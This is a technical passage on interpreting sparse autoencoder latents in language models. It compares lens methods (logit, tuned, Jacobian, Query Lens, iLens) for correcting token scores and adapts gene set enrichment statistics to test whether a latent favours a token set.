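| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The activating text has a clear theme but the top tokens have none, and most latents in the layer are the same | Later layers transform the direction, or representations drift between layers | Recompute the scores with a method that includes later layers, and see whether a theme appears |
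| The top tokens are the ones on which the latent is active | Tied embeddings | Look up whether the model ties its embeddings, and whether the activating text really continues with those tokens |
| The theme of the activating text changes from passage to passage | The latent's meaning depends on context | Steer with the latent in several passages and compare the results |
| The top tokens have no theme, and ablation barely changes the next token at that position | The latent steers attention | Ablate it and compare attention patterns in later layers and predictions at later positions |
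| Scores are all close to zero, or the top tokens almost never occur in text, and the latent is active on a large share of tokens | The latent acts through the final normalisation | Measure how much of $d_i$ lies in the least amplified directions of $W_U$, then ablate with the divisor free and with it fixed |
| The top tokens have a clear theme, but ablation leaves their logits almost unchanged | Later layers erase what the latent wrote | Follow the projection ratio of the latent's contribution from layer to layer |
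| The lowest tokens have a clear theme that matches the top tokens of an earlier latent | The latent erases what the earlier one wrote | Ablate the earlier latent and see whether the later one becomes less active |

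## Correcting the scores for what later layers do

The formula $W_U d_i$ treats a latent's decoder direction as if it reached the output unchanged. To correct the scores, an analyst can put a matrix $M_l$ between the two factors, to stand in for the layers after layer $l$:

$$s_i = W_U M_l\, d_i.$$

The logit lens sets $M_l$ to the identity. In the toy model with one later layer, the correct matrix turns the decoder direction (1, 0) into (0, 2), and the top token changes from " cat" to " sat". In a real model, the tuned lens learns the matrix from examples, the Jacobian lens computes it from the model's derivatives, and Query Lens applies the derivatives to one latent at a time without building the matrix. The final normalisation works as before, with $M_l d_i$ in place of $d_i$.

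### The tuned lens

The tuned lens gives each layer a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, and decodes a state $h$ from that layer as

$$W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h + b_l).$$

The matrix corrects for drift between layers, and the constant accounts for what the later layers add on average. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* fits both by gradient descent while keeping the model frozen. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, so the lens learns to predict the model's output, including its mistakes. Training starts from the identity and runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, about 66 million in total. Fitting every layer takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors, and fitted lenses for the most common models are available to download. A lens fitted to a base model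 also works well on fine-tuned versions of it.

The tuned lens predicts the model's output from whole states much better than the logit lens does. There is also some evidence that it relies on the same directions as the model. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the researchers searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed the same directions from the model. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

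The corrected scores for a latent are $W_U A_l d_i$, without the constant $b_l$. A latent with activation $f_i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to the state, and so adds $f_i A_l d_i$ to the corrected state, whatever $b_l$ is. Keeping the constant would add the same scores, $W_U b_l$, to every latent in the layer, which would pull the lists for unrelated latents towards the same tokens.

Lee and colleagues tested the tuned lens on latents in four models, leaving its constant term in. Its top 25 tokens were slightly worse than the logit lens's at predicting which tokens become more likely when one steers with the latent. Poor fitting doesn't explain this, because on whole states these tuned lenses came 42% to 76% closer to the final prediction than the logit lens did. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the lens learning from whole activations, which are dense combinations of many active latents. A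 single decoder direction has a different length and structure, so in their view the learned map doesn't carry over reliably.

Dropping the constant might help, but probably not in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) examined a tuned lens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, its matrix was effectively the identity, and the lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant, which is the same for every input. If other models are similar, removing the constant in those layers gives back the uncorrected scores.

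Another problem is that the lens is trained to predict the output, whether or not the direction causes it. Suppose a latent is active at the end of questions about the capital of France, and a later attention head brings in " Paris" from another position. The latent's direction then predicts " Paris" well, so the lens can learn to map the direction to that token even if removing the latent would leave the answer unchanged. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied the tuned lens to whole states. For a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, and its top tokens skipped the intermediate steps.

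### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in the same July 2026 paper, uses derivatives instead of a training loss. Let $h_{l,t}$ be the residual stream after layer $l$ at position $t$. The matrix of derivatives $\partial h_{\text{final},t'}/\partial h_{l,t}$ describes how a small change there alters the final state at position $t'$. The lens averages this matrix:

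$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

The average covers starting positions, all target positions at or after each starting position, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. Replacing $M_l$ with $J_l$ gives the latent's corrected scores, $W_U J_l d_i$.

Averaging keeps the part of a latent's effect that different texts have in common. Suppose later layers turn a latent's direction into (1, 1) in half of all texts and into (−1, 1) in the other half. The average is (0, 1). With the toy rows (2, 0) for " cat" and (0, 2) for " sat", the lens gives " sat" a score of 2 and " cat" a score of 0, even though the latent raises or lowers " cat" by 2 in every text.

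Filling in the matrix takes one backward pass per residual stream dimension for each passage, and each pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer. For GPT-2 small, that means 768 backward passes for each of 1,000 passages, which total 128,000 tokens. At $10^{13}$ multiply-adds a second, this would take about 20 minutes if a backward pass needs as much arithmetic as a forward one. By the same estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions would take nearly five days with 1,000 passages, or a little over an hour with 10. Ten passages were enough for the lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in the researchers' tests on Sonnet 4.5, and more data brought modest gains. Once the matrix is filled in, correcting a latent in GPT-2 small adds less than 2% to the computation needed to score it. The researchers have released their code, and Neuronpedia hosts the lens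 for some open models.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known intermediate concept, such as Mars in the example above, that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last, and on two sets it found almost none of the concepts.

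They also tested whether each token's direction under each lens (for the Jacobian lens, a row of $W_U J_l$) affects the model's output. On the multi-step questions, removing the direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much with the Jacobian lens as with either of the others. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also changed the answer to fit the new concept more often with the Jacobian lens.

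These results concern the concepts the model is using, which isn't quite what token scores are meant to measure. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The researchers consider this an advantage because they want to see intermediate steps. It may predict the next token poorly partly because its average includes later positions, so a high score means that the latent makes the token more likely now or later in the text. Someone who wants only the next token can restrict the average to $t' = t$. The researchers tried this variant, and another that holds the attention patterns fixed, and found broadly similar results on their tests. For latents, the restricted version seems the closer counterpart of $W_U d_i$, though this is an inference from the formula.

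The Jacobian lens also fails in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its top tokens are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and the token directions collapse into a small subspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do contain such content but an average of derivatives over so many layers misses it. In the last few layers, all three lenses agree because there is little left to correct. The Jacobian lens had its clearest advantage over the logit lens between about 38% and 58% of the way through the network, where the logit lens still missed most of the intermediate concepts.

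### SAE latents under the Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the lens to SAE latents, computing corrected scores for each latent's decoder direction and measuring the excess kurtosis of those scores. In an SAE with a million latents from the middle of Sonnet 4.5, most latents had low excess kurtosis and a small share had very high excess kurtosis.

One latent, with an excess kurtosis of 20.9, has "limits", "Limit" and "limit" among its top tokens, along with equivalent words in other languages. It is active on phrases like "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the next word is not "limit". The latent represents the idea of a limit in a form that the model could put into words where the context required it, so the label "promotes the word 'limit' next" would be wrong.

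Other latents with high kurtosis simply promote the next token. To separate the two groups, the researchers counted a latent as an output latent if, in the text where it is most active, the actual next token was among its top ten more than 10% of the time. After they excluded output latents, the share of latents above their kurtosis threshold peaked at about 15% of the dictionary.

Most of the rest seemed to track syntax and formatting. One is active on the variable of a loop that counts down, and another on the first digit of a page range in a citation. Their top tokens under the Jacobian lens are unrelated to what activates them. Correcting for later layers therefore doesn't give every latent a readable list, and some latents may have no theme.

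The comparisons between lenses used whole activations and the directions of single tokens. They don't show that corrected scores also better predict which tokens a latent raises, though that is a reasonable guess. Query Lens tests this directly.

### Query Lens

Query Lens uses the full derivative for a single latent. With $J_k$ for the Jacobian of each later attention or MLP block, the scores are

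$$s_i = W_U \Big[\prod_{k>l} (I + J_k)\Big] d_i.$$

The program starts with $u = d_i$ and replaces $u$ with $u + J_k u$ at each later block in turn, so it never has to multiply the matrices together. In the toy model, $u$ starts as (1, 0), attention adds (0, 0.5) to make (1, 0.5), and the MLP adds (−1, 1.5) to make (0, 2). Automatic differentiation does this in a single pass through the later layers.

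The Jacobians depend on the text, so Lee and colleagues computed them on a sample of about 33,000 tokens. For GPT-2 small, they repeated the procedure with three separate samples. On average, 89% of the tokens that appeared in any of a latent's three top-25 lists appeared in all three. Even a list this stable can be wrong in a particular context, because it describes only an average.

Averaging the Query Lens vectors over the sample should give the same scores as a Jacobian lens restricted to $t' = t$ and fitted on the same text, because averaging the matrices and then multiplying by $d_i$ is the same as multiplying first and then averaging. Query Lens takes one pass over the sample per latent, while computing the matrix takes one per dimension of the residual stream. Query Lens therefore takes far fewer passes for a handful of latents, but for all 24,576 latents of a GPT-2 small SAE, the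 matrix takes 32 times fewer.

### How well the corrected lists predict steering

To compare the methods, Lee and colleagues used their output score, which is the overlap between a list's 25 tokens and the 25 tokens that rise most under steering. They sampled 100 latents per layer, using every layer of GPT-2 small and four layers in the other models.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
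|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.57% | 12.03% | 15.24% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.13% | 5.38% | 10.63% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.84% | 7.81% | 9.26% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 8.31% | 8.14% | 9.36% |

Query Lens did best in all four models. Its gain is well outside the margin of error in GPT-2 small and Gemma 3 270M, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the other two. The scores are low everywhere. Of the 25 tokens that rise most, Query Lens lists an average of 3.8 in GPT-2 small, up from 3.1, and 2.3 in Gemma 3 1B, up from 2.0. For a Gemma 3 4B SAE with about 65,000 latents, it scored 3.53%, which is less than one correct token per list.

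The linear approximation may not be the main reason for these low scores. Lee and colleagues also tried a method with no approximation, which sets a latent's activation to 1, 5 or 10 on the sample text, runs the rest of the model and ranks tokens by how much their logits change. With the best of the three settings for each model, it scored 13.61%, 9.74%, 8.37% and 8.89%, between the logit lens and Query Lens for every model. Even effects measured directly on one set of texts are therefore a poor guide to which tokens rise most in another. This suggests that much of the shortfall comes from differences between contexts and between steering strengths, which a single list of tokens can't capture.

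The gains were larger for some transcoders. In Qwen 3 4B, the output score rose from 1.32% with the logit lens to 6.93% with Query Lens, and in Qwen 3 1.7B it rose from 1.77% to 4.58%.

Lee and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5-nano, rate from 0 to 10 how well each top-token list fitted a single theme. Query Lens raised the average from 4.87 to 5.95 in GPT-2 small and from 5.06 to 6.96 in Qwen 3 1.7B. For latent 8824 in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, the list includes " Unicode", " FreeBSD", " Linux" and " crypto", and steering with the latent produced text about Linux tools and a crypto game market. But accuracy may not rise as much as coherence. In Qwen, the rating improved by more than a third, but the output score by only about an eighth.

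### When the full correction is too much

Close to the output, including the later layers can make the list worse. Lee and colleagues compared the logit lens with two corrections in Gemma 3 1B, using a smaller SAE than in the main test. The full correction is Query Lens as above. The first-order correction keeps the latent's direction and each later block's response to it, but drops responses to other blocks' responses:

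$$s_i \approx W_U\Big[I + \sum_{k>l} J_k\Big] d_i.$$

In the toy model, this gives " sat" a score of 3 instead of 4 and leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

| Layer (of 26) | Logit lens | First-order | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

At layer 7 both corrections more than quadruple the output score, while at layer 22 the uncorrected scores are best. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between signal and noise. Each extra term adds some of the latent's real effect, but also adds noise because it varies from text to text. By their measure, the full direction at layer 7 varies with context nearly three times as much as the first-order one (0.89 against 0.32), yet it predicts no better. At layer 22 the direct effect already dominates, so the extra terms mostly add noise.

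No method was best for every latent, even within a layer. Choosing the best of the three for each latent after the fact would have raised the score to 21.3% at layer 22 and 5.9% at layer 7, but nobody has yet found a way to choose in advance. First-order scores are a sensible default because they matched or beat the full correction in all four layers and never fell far behind the logit lens.

### The encoder side

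Query Lens can also run backwards, from a latent's encoder direction to the input, to find the tokens that activate it. The scores are

$$e_i^\top \Big[\prod_{k\le l} (I + J_k)\Big] \hat{E}.$$

The matrix $\hat{E}$ has one column for each token, containing that token's embedding minus the embedding of the token currently in the text, scaled to length 1. It uses these differences because a model's input can only change by swapping one token for another. The derivative is of the encoder's output before its activation function. After the activation function, an inactive latent stays at zero under small input changes, so its derivative would be zero and provide no information.

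The input score measures how well this works. For each latent, Lee and colleagues took at least 20 sentences that activate it, picked the token in each that activated it most strongly, and counted how many of those tokens were among the method's top 25.

| Model | Encoder direction, uncorrected | Encoder direction, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.84% | 39.32% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.71% | 21.82% |
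| Gemma 3 1B | 1.74% | 14.14% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.91% | 21.69% |

This improvement is far bigger than the one on the output side. For latent 35333 in layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B, the uncorrected list is a jumble of fragments in several scripts, while the corrected list starts with " bank", " Banks" and " banking", followed by words for "bank" in Russian, Korean, Hindi and other languages.

The two corrected lists are not interchangeable. In GPT-2 small, the encoder list had an output score of 1.97%, lower than that of the uncorrected decoder list. The corrected decoder list had an input score of 26.43%, so many latents evidently promote tokens that also activate them. An analyst who already has activating text gains little from the encoder list, because the text directly shows what activates the latent, along with the surrounding words. The encoder list is more useful for checking many latents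 quickly, or when nobody has collected activating text for a model.

### Why an average of derivatives works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues justified the Jacobian lens mainly by experiment. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, look for a mathematical reason. They treat the average of the present and later final states as a function $f$ of the activation $h$, and ask which straight-line rule best predicts $f(h)$ from $h$ over all the text. The answer is ordinary least squares, whose slope is $\text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. A result known as Stein's lemma shows that this slope equals the average derivative if $h$ has a normal distribution:

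$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

As a one-dimensional example of the condition's effect, let $f(h) = h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If $h$ is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the least-squares line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1.

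Yan and colleagues split the lens's error into two parts, one from the curvature of $f$ and one from activations not being normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, both parts are smaller in layers closer to the output, which would explain why the lens fails in early layers.

That explanation carries over to latents only in part. To predict the final state from a whole activation, the least-squares slope is the right target, and the average derivative differs from it if activations aren't normally distributed. But the effect of slightly increasing a latent's activation is, by definition, measured by the average derivative, whatever the distribution. Curvature still matters because a real activation is not a small change. Raising a latent from 0 to 30 can have quite a different effect from 30 times its derivative.

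Yan and colleagues also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Some of these pairs join a position to itself or to a near neighbour. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The remaining pairs may add mostly noise, so the researchers rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20% of pairs. On the same kinds of prompts as in the original tests, an intermediate concept then reached the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. With only the strongest 1% of pairs, the average fell to 16.5.

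The filter didn't help on every task. On multi-step questions, keeping the strongest 20% of pairs did slightly worse than keeping all of them. Keeping only the pairs that join a position to itself, as the restricted lens for latents does, gave 17.1, a modest loss compared with the full average, and slightly improved next-token prediction. The researchers describe the work as still in progress, and they tested one model, using whole activations.

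### A nonlinear alternative

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) runs the state at one position through the rest of the model, whereas every method so far replaces the later layers with something linear. The position can attend only to itself, so no information comes in from the rest of the text, but the MLPs and normalisations work as usual. By default, the method also scales down the updates of the last fifth of the layers, which tend to push the state towards the next token. It needs no fitting, only one pass through the remaining layers for each state.

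Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested iLens on 18 language models and 14 models that can process images. In most of them, it found the target concept in the top ten tokens more often than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, and often at an earlier layer. One of the clearest results was for Qwen3-VL-8B on images, where iLens succeeded 54.7% of the time on average, compared with 25.1% for Patchscopes, a method that inserts the state into a different prompt and lets the model continue.

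iLens reads whole states, and applying it to latents would be an extension of the method. Running a bare decoder direction through the MLPs would be a mistake, because they never receive such an input in normal use and their response to it could be meaningless. A better approach would be to take a real state on which the latent is active, run iLens with and without the latent's contribution $f_i d_i$, and subtract one set of logits from the other. The result would include the curvature that a derivative misses. It would leave out any effect on which other positions the model attends to, so it would be a poor choice for latents that steer attention.

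### Choosing a correction

The plain scores are the best choice near the output. The layer at which they become the best choice depends on the model. In Lee and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 1B, it is somewhere between layers 17 and 22 of 26. Before scoring a whole dictionary, it is worth steering with a few dozen latents from the layer and comparing the output scores of the plain, first-order and full lists. This test takes far less computing than correcting the scores of thousands of latents with a method that turns out to make them worse.

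A correction is usually worth making in the middle layers. For a few latents, the first-order version of Query Lens needs the least computing of the options with direct evidence behind them. For a whole dictionary, the restricted Jacobian lens should give about the same result as the full version of Query Lens with less computing, if the algebra above holds in practice. The unrestricted Jacobian lens instead shows which words the latent makes the model more disposed to use later on. A label based on it should make this clear, because "makes the model more likely to mention limits" is a different claim from "promotes ' limit' as the next token". A tuned lens is good for following the model's prediction from layer to layer, but there is little reason to fit one for latents.

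In the first third of the network, no correction has given reliable lists. Query Lens improved the output score most in relative terms there, but at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B it still found only about one of the 25 tokens. An analyst labeling such a latent will learn more from its activating text, and can use the corrected list as a source of possible tokens to watch when changing the latent's activation.

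## Testing whether a latent favours a set of tokens

A reader can find a theme in a list of top tokens, plain or corrected, even when the list is only noise. The reader also chooses the theme after seeing the tokens, and looks at only ten or thirty of 50,257. An analyst can avoid these problems by first fixing a set of tokens, such as all tokens made of digits, and then testing whether those tokens cluster at one end of the full ranking. The test and most of what people know about how it goes wrong come from biology.

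### Gene set enrichment analysis

In a typical gene expression experiment, biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in two groups of samples, such as tumours that respond to a drug and tumours that don't. They then rank the genes by how strongly each one's activity correlates with the difference between the groups. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo et al., 2005) describes several problems with reading only the top genes. Sometimes no gene stands out from the noise, and sometimes many do but have nothing obvious in common. Different studies of the same disease can also produce very different lists. When two lung cancer studies each listed the 100 genes most associated with a poor outcome, the lists shared only 12 genes.

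Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) tests groups of genes that biologists have already linked, for example because they work in the same chemical pathway. Researchers used an earlier version to find that genes for oxidative phosphorylation, a step in how cells produce energy, were less active in the muscles of people with diabetes. The decrease averaged only 20% per gene but was consistent across the set. In two lung cancer studies, about half of the gene sets that were significant in one were also significant in the other.

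*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* applied the method to latents under the name token set enrichment analysis (TSEA). Bloom and Lin call it "a kind of 'reverse probing'", because a probe starts with labelled examples and looks for a direction that separates them, while TSEA starts with a direction from the SAE and looks for labels that it separates.

| | GSEA | TSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the ranking | Genes | Tokens |
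| What ranks them | Correlation with the difference between groups | The latent's token scores |
| Hypothesis | A gene set | A token set |
| Repeated measurements | Many samples, such as patients | None |

The last row causes most of the difficulty with significance, because GSEA relies on its samples to work out what chance alone would produce.

### The running sum

The calculation goes down the ranking from the highest score to the lowest, keeping a running sum that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. The sum starts at zero and also ends there, because the steps up total 1 and the steps down total −1. The enrichment score is the sum's largest deviation from zero, with its sign. If the set's tokens are concentrated at the top of the ranking, the sum rises early and the score is close to 1, while a concentration at the bottom gives a score close to −1.

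For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens and a set $S$ with $m$ members, the sum at rank $i$ is the difference between two fractions:

$$P_{\text{hit}}(i) = \sum_{\substack{t \in S \\ \text{rank}(t) \le i}} \frac{|s_t|^{\beta}}{\sum_{u \in S} |s_u|^{\beta}}, \qquad P_{\text{miss}}(i) = \sum_{\substack{t \notin S \\ \text{rank}(t) \le i}} \frac{1}{N-m}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how much the scores affect the result. With $\beta = 0$, every member adds $1/m$, and the result is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With $\beta = 1$, the value that Subramanian and colleagues use, each member adds an amount proportional to the size of its score.

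For example, in a vocabulary of ten tokens, a set might have three members at ranks 1, 2 and 5, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Without weights, each member adds 1/3 and each non-member subtracts 1/7. With weights, the members add 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

| Rank | Score | In the set | Sum, unweighted | Sum, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | Yes | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2.0 | Yes | 0.667 | **0.833** |
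| 3 | 1.6 | No | 0.524 | 0.690 |
| 4 | 1.2 | No | 0.381 | 0.548 |
| 5 | 1.0 | Yes | **0.714** | 0.714 |
| 6 | −0.4 | No | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| 7 | −1.1 | No | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 8 | −1.8 | No | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 9 | −2.3 | No | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 10 | −3.2 | No | 0 | 0 |

The unweighted enrichment score is 0.714, at rank 5, and the weighted score is 0.833, at rank 2. For a positive score, the set members at or before the peak form the leading edge, which Subramanian and colleagues interpret as the core of the set. Here the leading edge contains all three members when the score is unweighted, but only the top two when it is weighted. In Subramanian and colleagues' data, three gene sets that looked like separate findings had the same four genes in their leading edges, so they probably reflected one process. The leading edge of a token set can similarly show that a latent favours only some of the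 tokens in the set.

GSEA originally used equal steps. Subramanian and colleagues weighted them because sets clustered near the middle of the ranking, where genes have little to do with the difference between groups, were getting high enrichment scores. In one comparison of male and female cells, a set of immune genes had a p-value of 0.023 with equal steps and 0.54 with weighted ones. The same problem could easily arise with tokens. A token whose row in $W_U$ has a very small norm has a score near zero for every latent, so a set of such tokens will always cluster near the middle of the ranking.

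The weights only partly prevent this, because a set's steps up add to 1 however small its scores are. If the three members were at ranks 5, 6 and 7, the enrichment score would be −0.571 with or without weights. Weighting can also raise the enrichment score when a member moves down the ranking. If the third member were at rank 6, with a score of −0.4, instead of rank 5, the weighted enrichment score would rise to 0.926, because the weak member would make up a smaller share of the set's total weight.

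The weighted enrichment score also changes when a constant is added to every token score. Adding 2 to all ten token scores lowers it from 0.833 to 0.75, even though the token probabilities stay the same. Anyone using weights should therefore centre the scores across the vocabulary first. Centring doesn't affect the unweighted version, which uses only ranks. Bloom and Lin describe the running sum without mentioning weights.

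### Rank sums and top lists

A simpler way to compare a set with a ranking is the rank-sum test, which adds up the members' ranks. An equivalent statistic, the AUC, is easier to interpret because it is the share of pairs of one member and one non-member in which the member ranks higher. In the example, the members at ranks 1 and 2 each outrank all seven non-members, and the one at rank 5 outranks five, so the AUC is 19/21, or 0.905. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that members tend to rank neither higher nor lower than non-members.

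The hypergeometric test uses only the top of the ranked list. The analyst chooses a cutoff, counts the set's members above it and calculates how often a random set of the same size would have at least as many. Suppose the list has ten tokens and all three members of the set are in the top five. Of the 120 ways to choose three tokens from ten, 10 have all three in the top five, so the p-value is 10/120, or 0.083.

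Counting the same 120 possibilities gives a one-sided p-value for each of the other statistics:

| Statistic | Value | Sets scoring as high (of 120) | p-value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted enrichment score | 0.714 | 10 | 0.083 | Are the members concentrated in some part of the ranking? |
| Weighted enrichment score | 0.833 | 6 | 0.050 | Are they concentrated, counting those with large scores most? |
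| AUC | 0.905 | 4 | 0.033 | Does a typical member outrank a typical non-member? |
| Members in the top five | 3 | 10 | 0.083 | Does the top of the list have more members than chance would put there? |

One ranking produces p-values from 0.033 to 0.083, so an analyst who tries all four and reports the smallest will overstate the evidence. (GSEA compares a positive score only with random scores that are also positive. That would roughly double the first p-value, to about 0.17.)

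The statistics differ much more when a latent favours only part of a set. GPT-2's vocabulary has 1,691 all-digit tokens. Suppose a latent ranks 50 of them first and scatters the rest evenly through the ranking. The AUC is then 0.515, and the unweighted sum is only 0.03 after the first 50 tokens, so by either measure the latent would seem to have little to do with numbers. If the scores of the 50 are ten times the typical size, the weighted sum reaches 0.23. The hypergeometric test on the top 50 gives the clearest result, because all 50 tokens are in the set, compared with about 1.7 expected by chance.

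A hypergeometric test on the top of a ranking can miss a small change across a whole set that a test on the full ranking detects. In the diabetes data, a hypergeometric test on the most changed genes missed the oxidative phosphorylation set (p = 0.08), while GSEA found it (p = 0.008). The hypergeometric result also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. For latents, it makes sense to use the top-list test for a narrow set that might fill the top of the ranking and the AUC for a broad one, such as tokens that start with a space, as long as you choose the test before seeing the result.

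### Why shuffling the tokens gives false positives

All the p-values above come from relabelling. They compare the real set with sets of the same size drawn at random from the vocabulary, as if someone had shuffled the labels "member" and "non-member" among the tokens. In a real vocabulary there are far too many possible sets to count, so a program would draw a few thousand or use a formula. Enrichment scores from sets of different sizes can't be compared without some such calculation. For the unweighted version, 5% of random sets have a score further from zero than about

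$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{N}{m(N-m)}}.$$

That is 0.093 for a set of 216 tokens but 0.013 for one of 33,135, so a score of 0.05 would be within the random range for the small set but far outside it for the large one.

Shuffling treats tokens as independent, but tokens with similar rows in $W_U$ tend to get similar scores. In the extreme case where all 100 tokens in a set have identical rows, they get identical scores for every latent and are always next to one another in the ranking. The running sum rises by 1 across them, so it must be at least 0.5 away from zero either just before or just after them. Under shuffling, a distance of 0.136 is enough for a set of 100 to be significant at the 5% level, so this set would be significant for every latent in the dictionary, including latents unrelated to it.

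Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, trace the problem to the meaning of a p-value, which estimates how often a repeat of the experiment would give such a strong result by chance. Biologists repeat an experiment by measuring the same genes in new patients, but shuffling genes corresponds to drawing new genes for the same patients. Goeman and Bühlmann call the resulting p-values "wildly anti-conservative", meaning far too small. For a latent, shuffling tokens corresponds to drawing a new vocabulary, even though the vocabulary is fixed and the latent's direction could have been different.

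A short calculation shows the size of the error. Suppose the scores of the $m$ members each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $r$ with one another. Their sum has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, so the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)r].$$

If the members were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the variance inflation factor.

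Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, simulated experiments in which no gene differed between the groups, but the 100 genes in one set had a correlation of 0.05 with each other. Four existing tests that treated genes as independent found a significant difference in 37% to 42% of the experiments, when they should have found one in 5%. The formula predicts about this rate. The inflation factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the standard deviation of the set's mean is about 2.4 times what the tests assume. A result that the tests place 1.96 standard errors from zero is therefore only about 0.8 standard errors away, and chance produces a result at least that far from zero 42% of the time.

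The factor grows with the size of the set. For the 1,691 digit tokens, a correlation of 0.05 gives

$$1 + 1{,}690 \times 0.05 = 85.5,$$

and the mean varies 9.2 times as much as under independence. By the same calculation, a shuffling test at the 5% level would find about 83% of unrelated latents significant. The value 0.05 is only an illustration, and the real correlation could be higher. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, from October 2026, has a real case of similar size. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* estimates a correlation of 0.185 for a set of 1,538 gene transcripts, which gives a factor of 285. The set has as much information as 5.4 independent transcripts, though the estimate rests on few samples and may be too high.

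Adding more tokens to the set hardly helps, because the effective number of independent tokens, which is $m$ divided by the inflation factor, can never exceed $1/r$. With a correlation of $r = 0.05$, the 1,691 digit tokens are equivalent to 19.8 independent ones, and a set of 16,777 would be equivalent to 20.

Correlation may also explain why some token sets had higher enrichment scores than others across latents in general. Bloom and Lin noticed this pattern but could not explain it, and set size didn't seem to be the reason. A set whose members have similar rows would score far from zero for almost any direction, as the 100 identical tokens do. This is an inference, since Bloom and Lin did not measure how similar the rows were.

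### Random directions

GSEA avoids the problem by shuffling the samples instead of the genes. It randomly reassigns the labels "responds" and "doesn't respond" to the tumours, then ranks the genes again. This removes any real difference between the groups but preserves the correlations between genes. Subramanian and colleagues repeat the shuffling 1,000 times for each set. When there are too few samples, they shuffle the genes instead, but they recommend this only for generating hypotheses because of the false positives.

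A latent has no samples to shuffle, so the nearest equivalent is to repeatedly replace its direction with a random one and recompute the statistic, keeping $W_U$ and the token set fixed. Similar tokens stay similar in every repeat. The rest of this comparison of null distributions is inferred from the algebra and the genetics literature, not from published tests on latents.

For random directions, the correlation in the inflation formula has a simple meaning. If every direction is equally likely, the correlation between the scores of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their rows. The average correlation of a set is therefore the average cosine over all pairs of members. There are 1.4 million pairs among the digit tokens, but one can scale every row to length 1, take the average of the scaled rows and call its length $a$. The average cosine is then

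$$r = \frac{m a^2 - 1}{m - 1}.$$

Wu and Smyth's test, Camera, has to estimate the correlation from a limited number of samples, but here we can calculate it exactly, once per token set.

The closest precedent in genetics is *Principal component gene set enrichment (PCGSE)*, which tests gene sets against directions found in the data rather than against a difference between groups. Its adjustment for correlation assumes, as Camera's does, that only members of the set are correlated with one another. Tokens often break this assumption. For example, a list of common first names leaves out rarer names with very similar rows. Camera also assumes that all the scores have equal variance, and *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* reports that most gene sets violate this. A vocabulary whose rows differ in length violates it too, because the variance of a token's score for a random direction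 is proportional to the squared length of its row.

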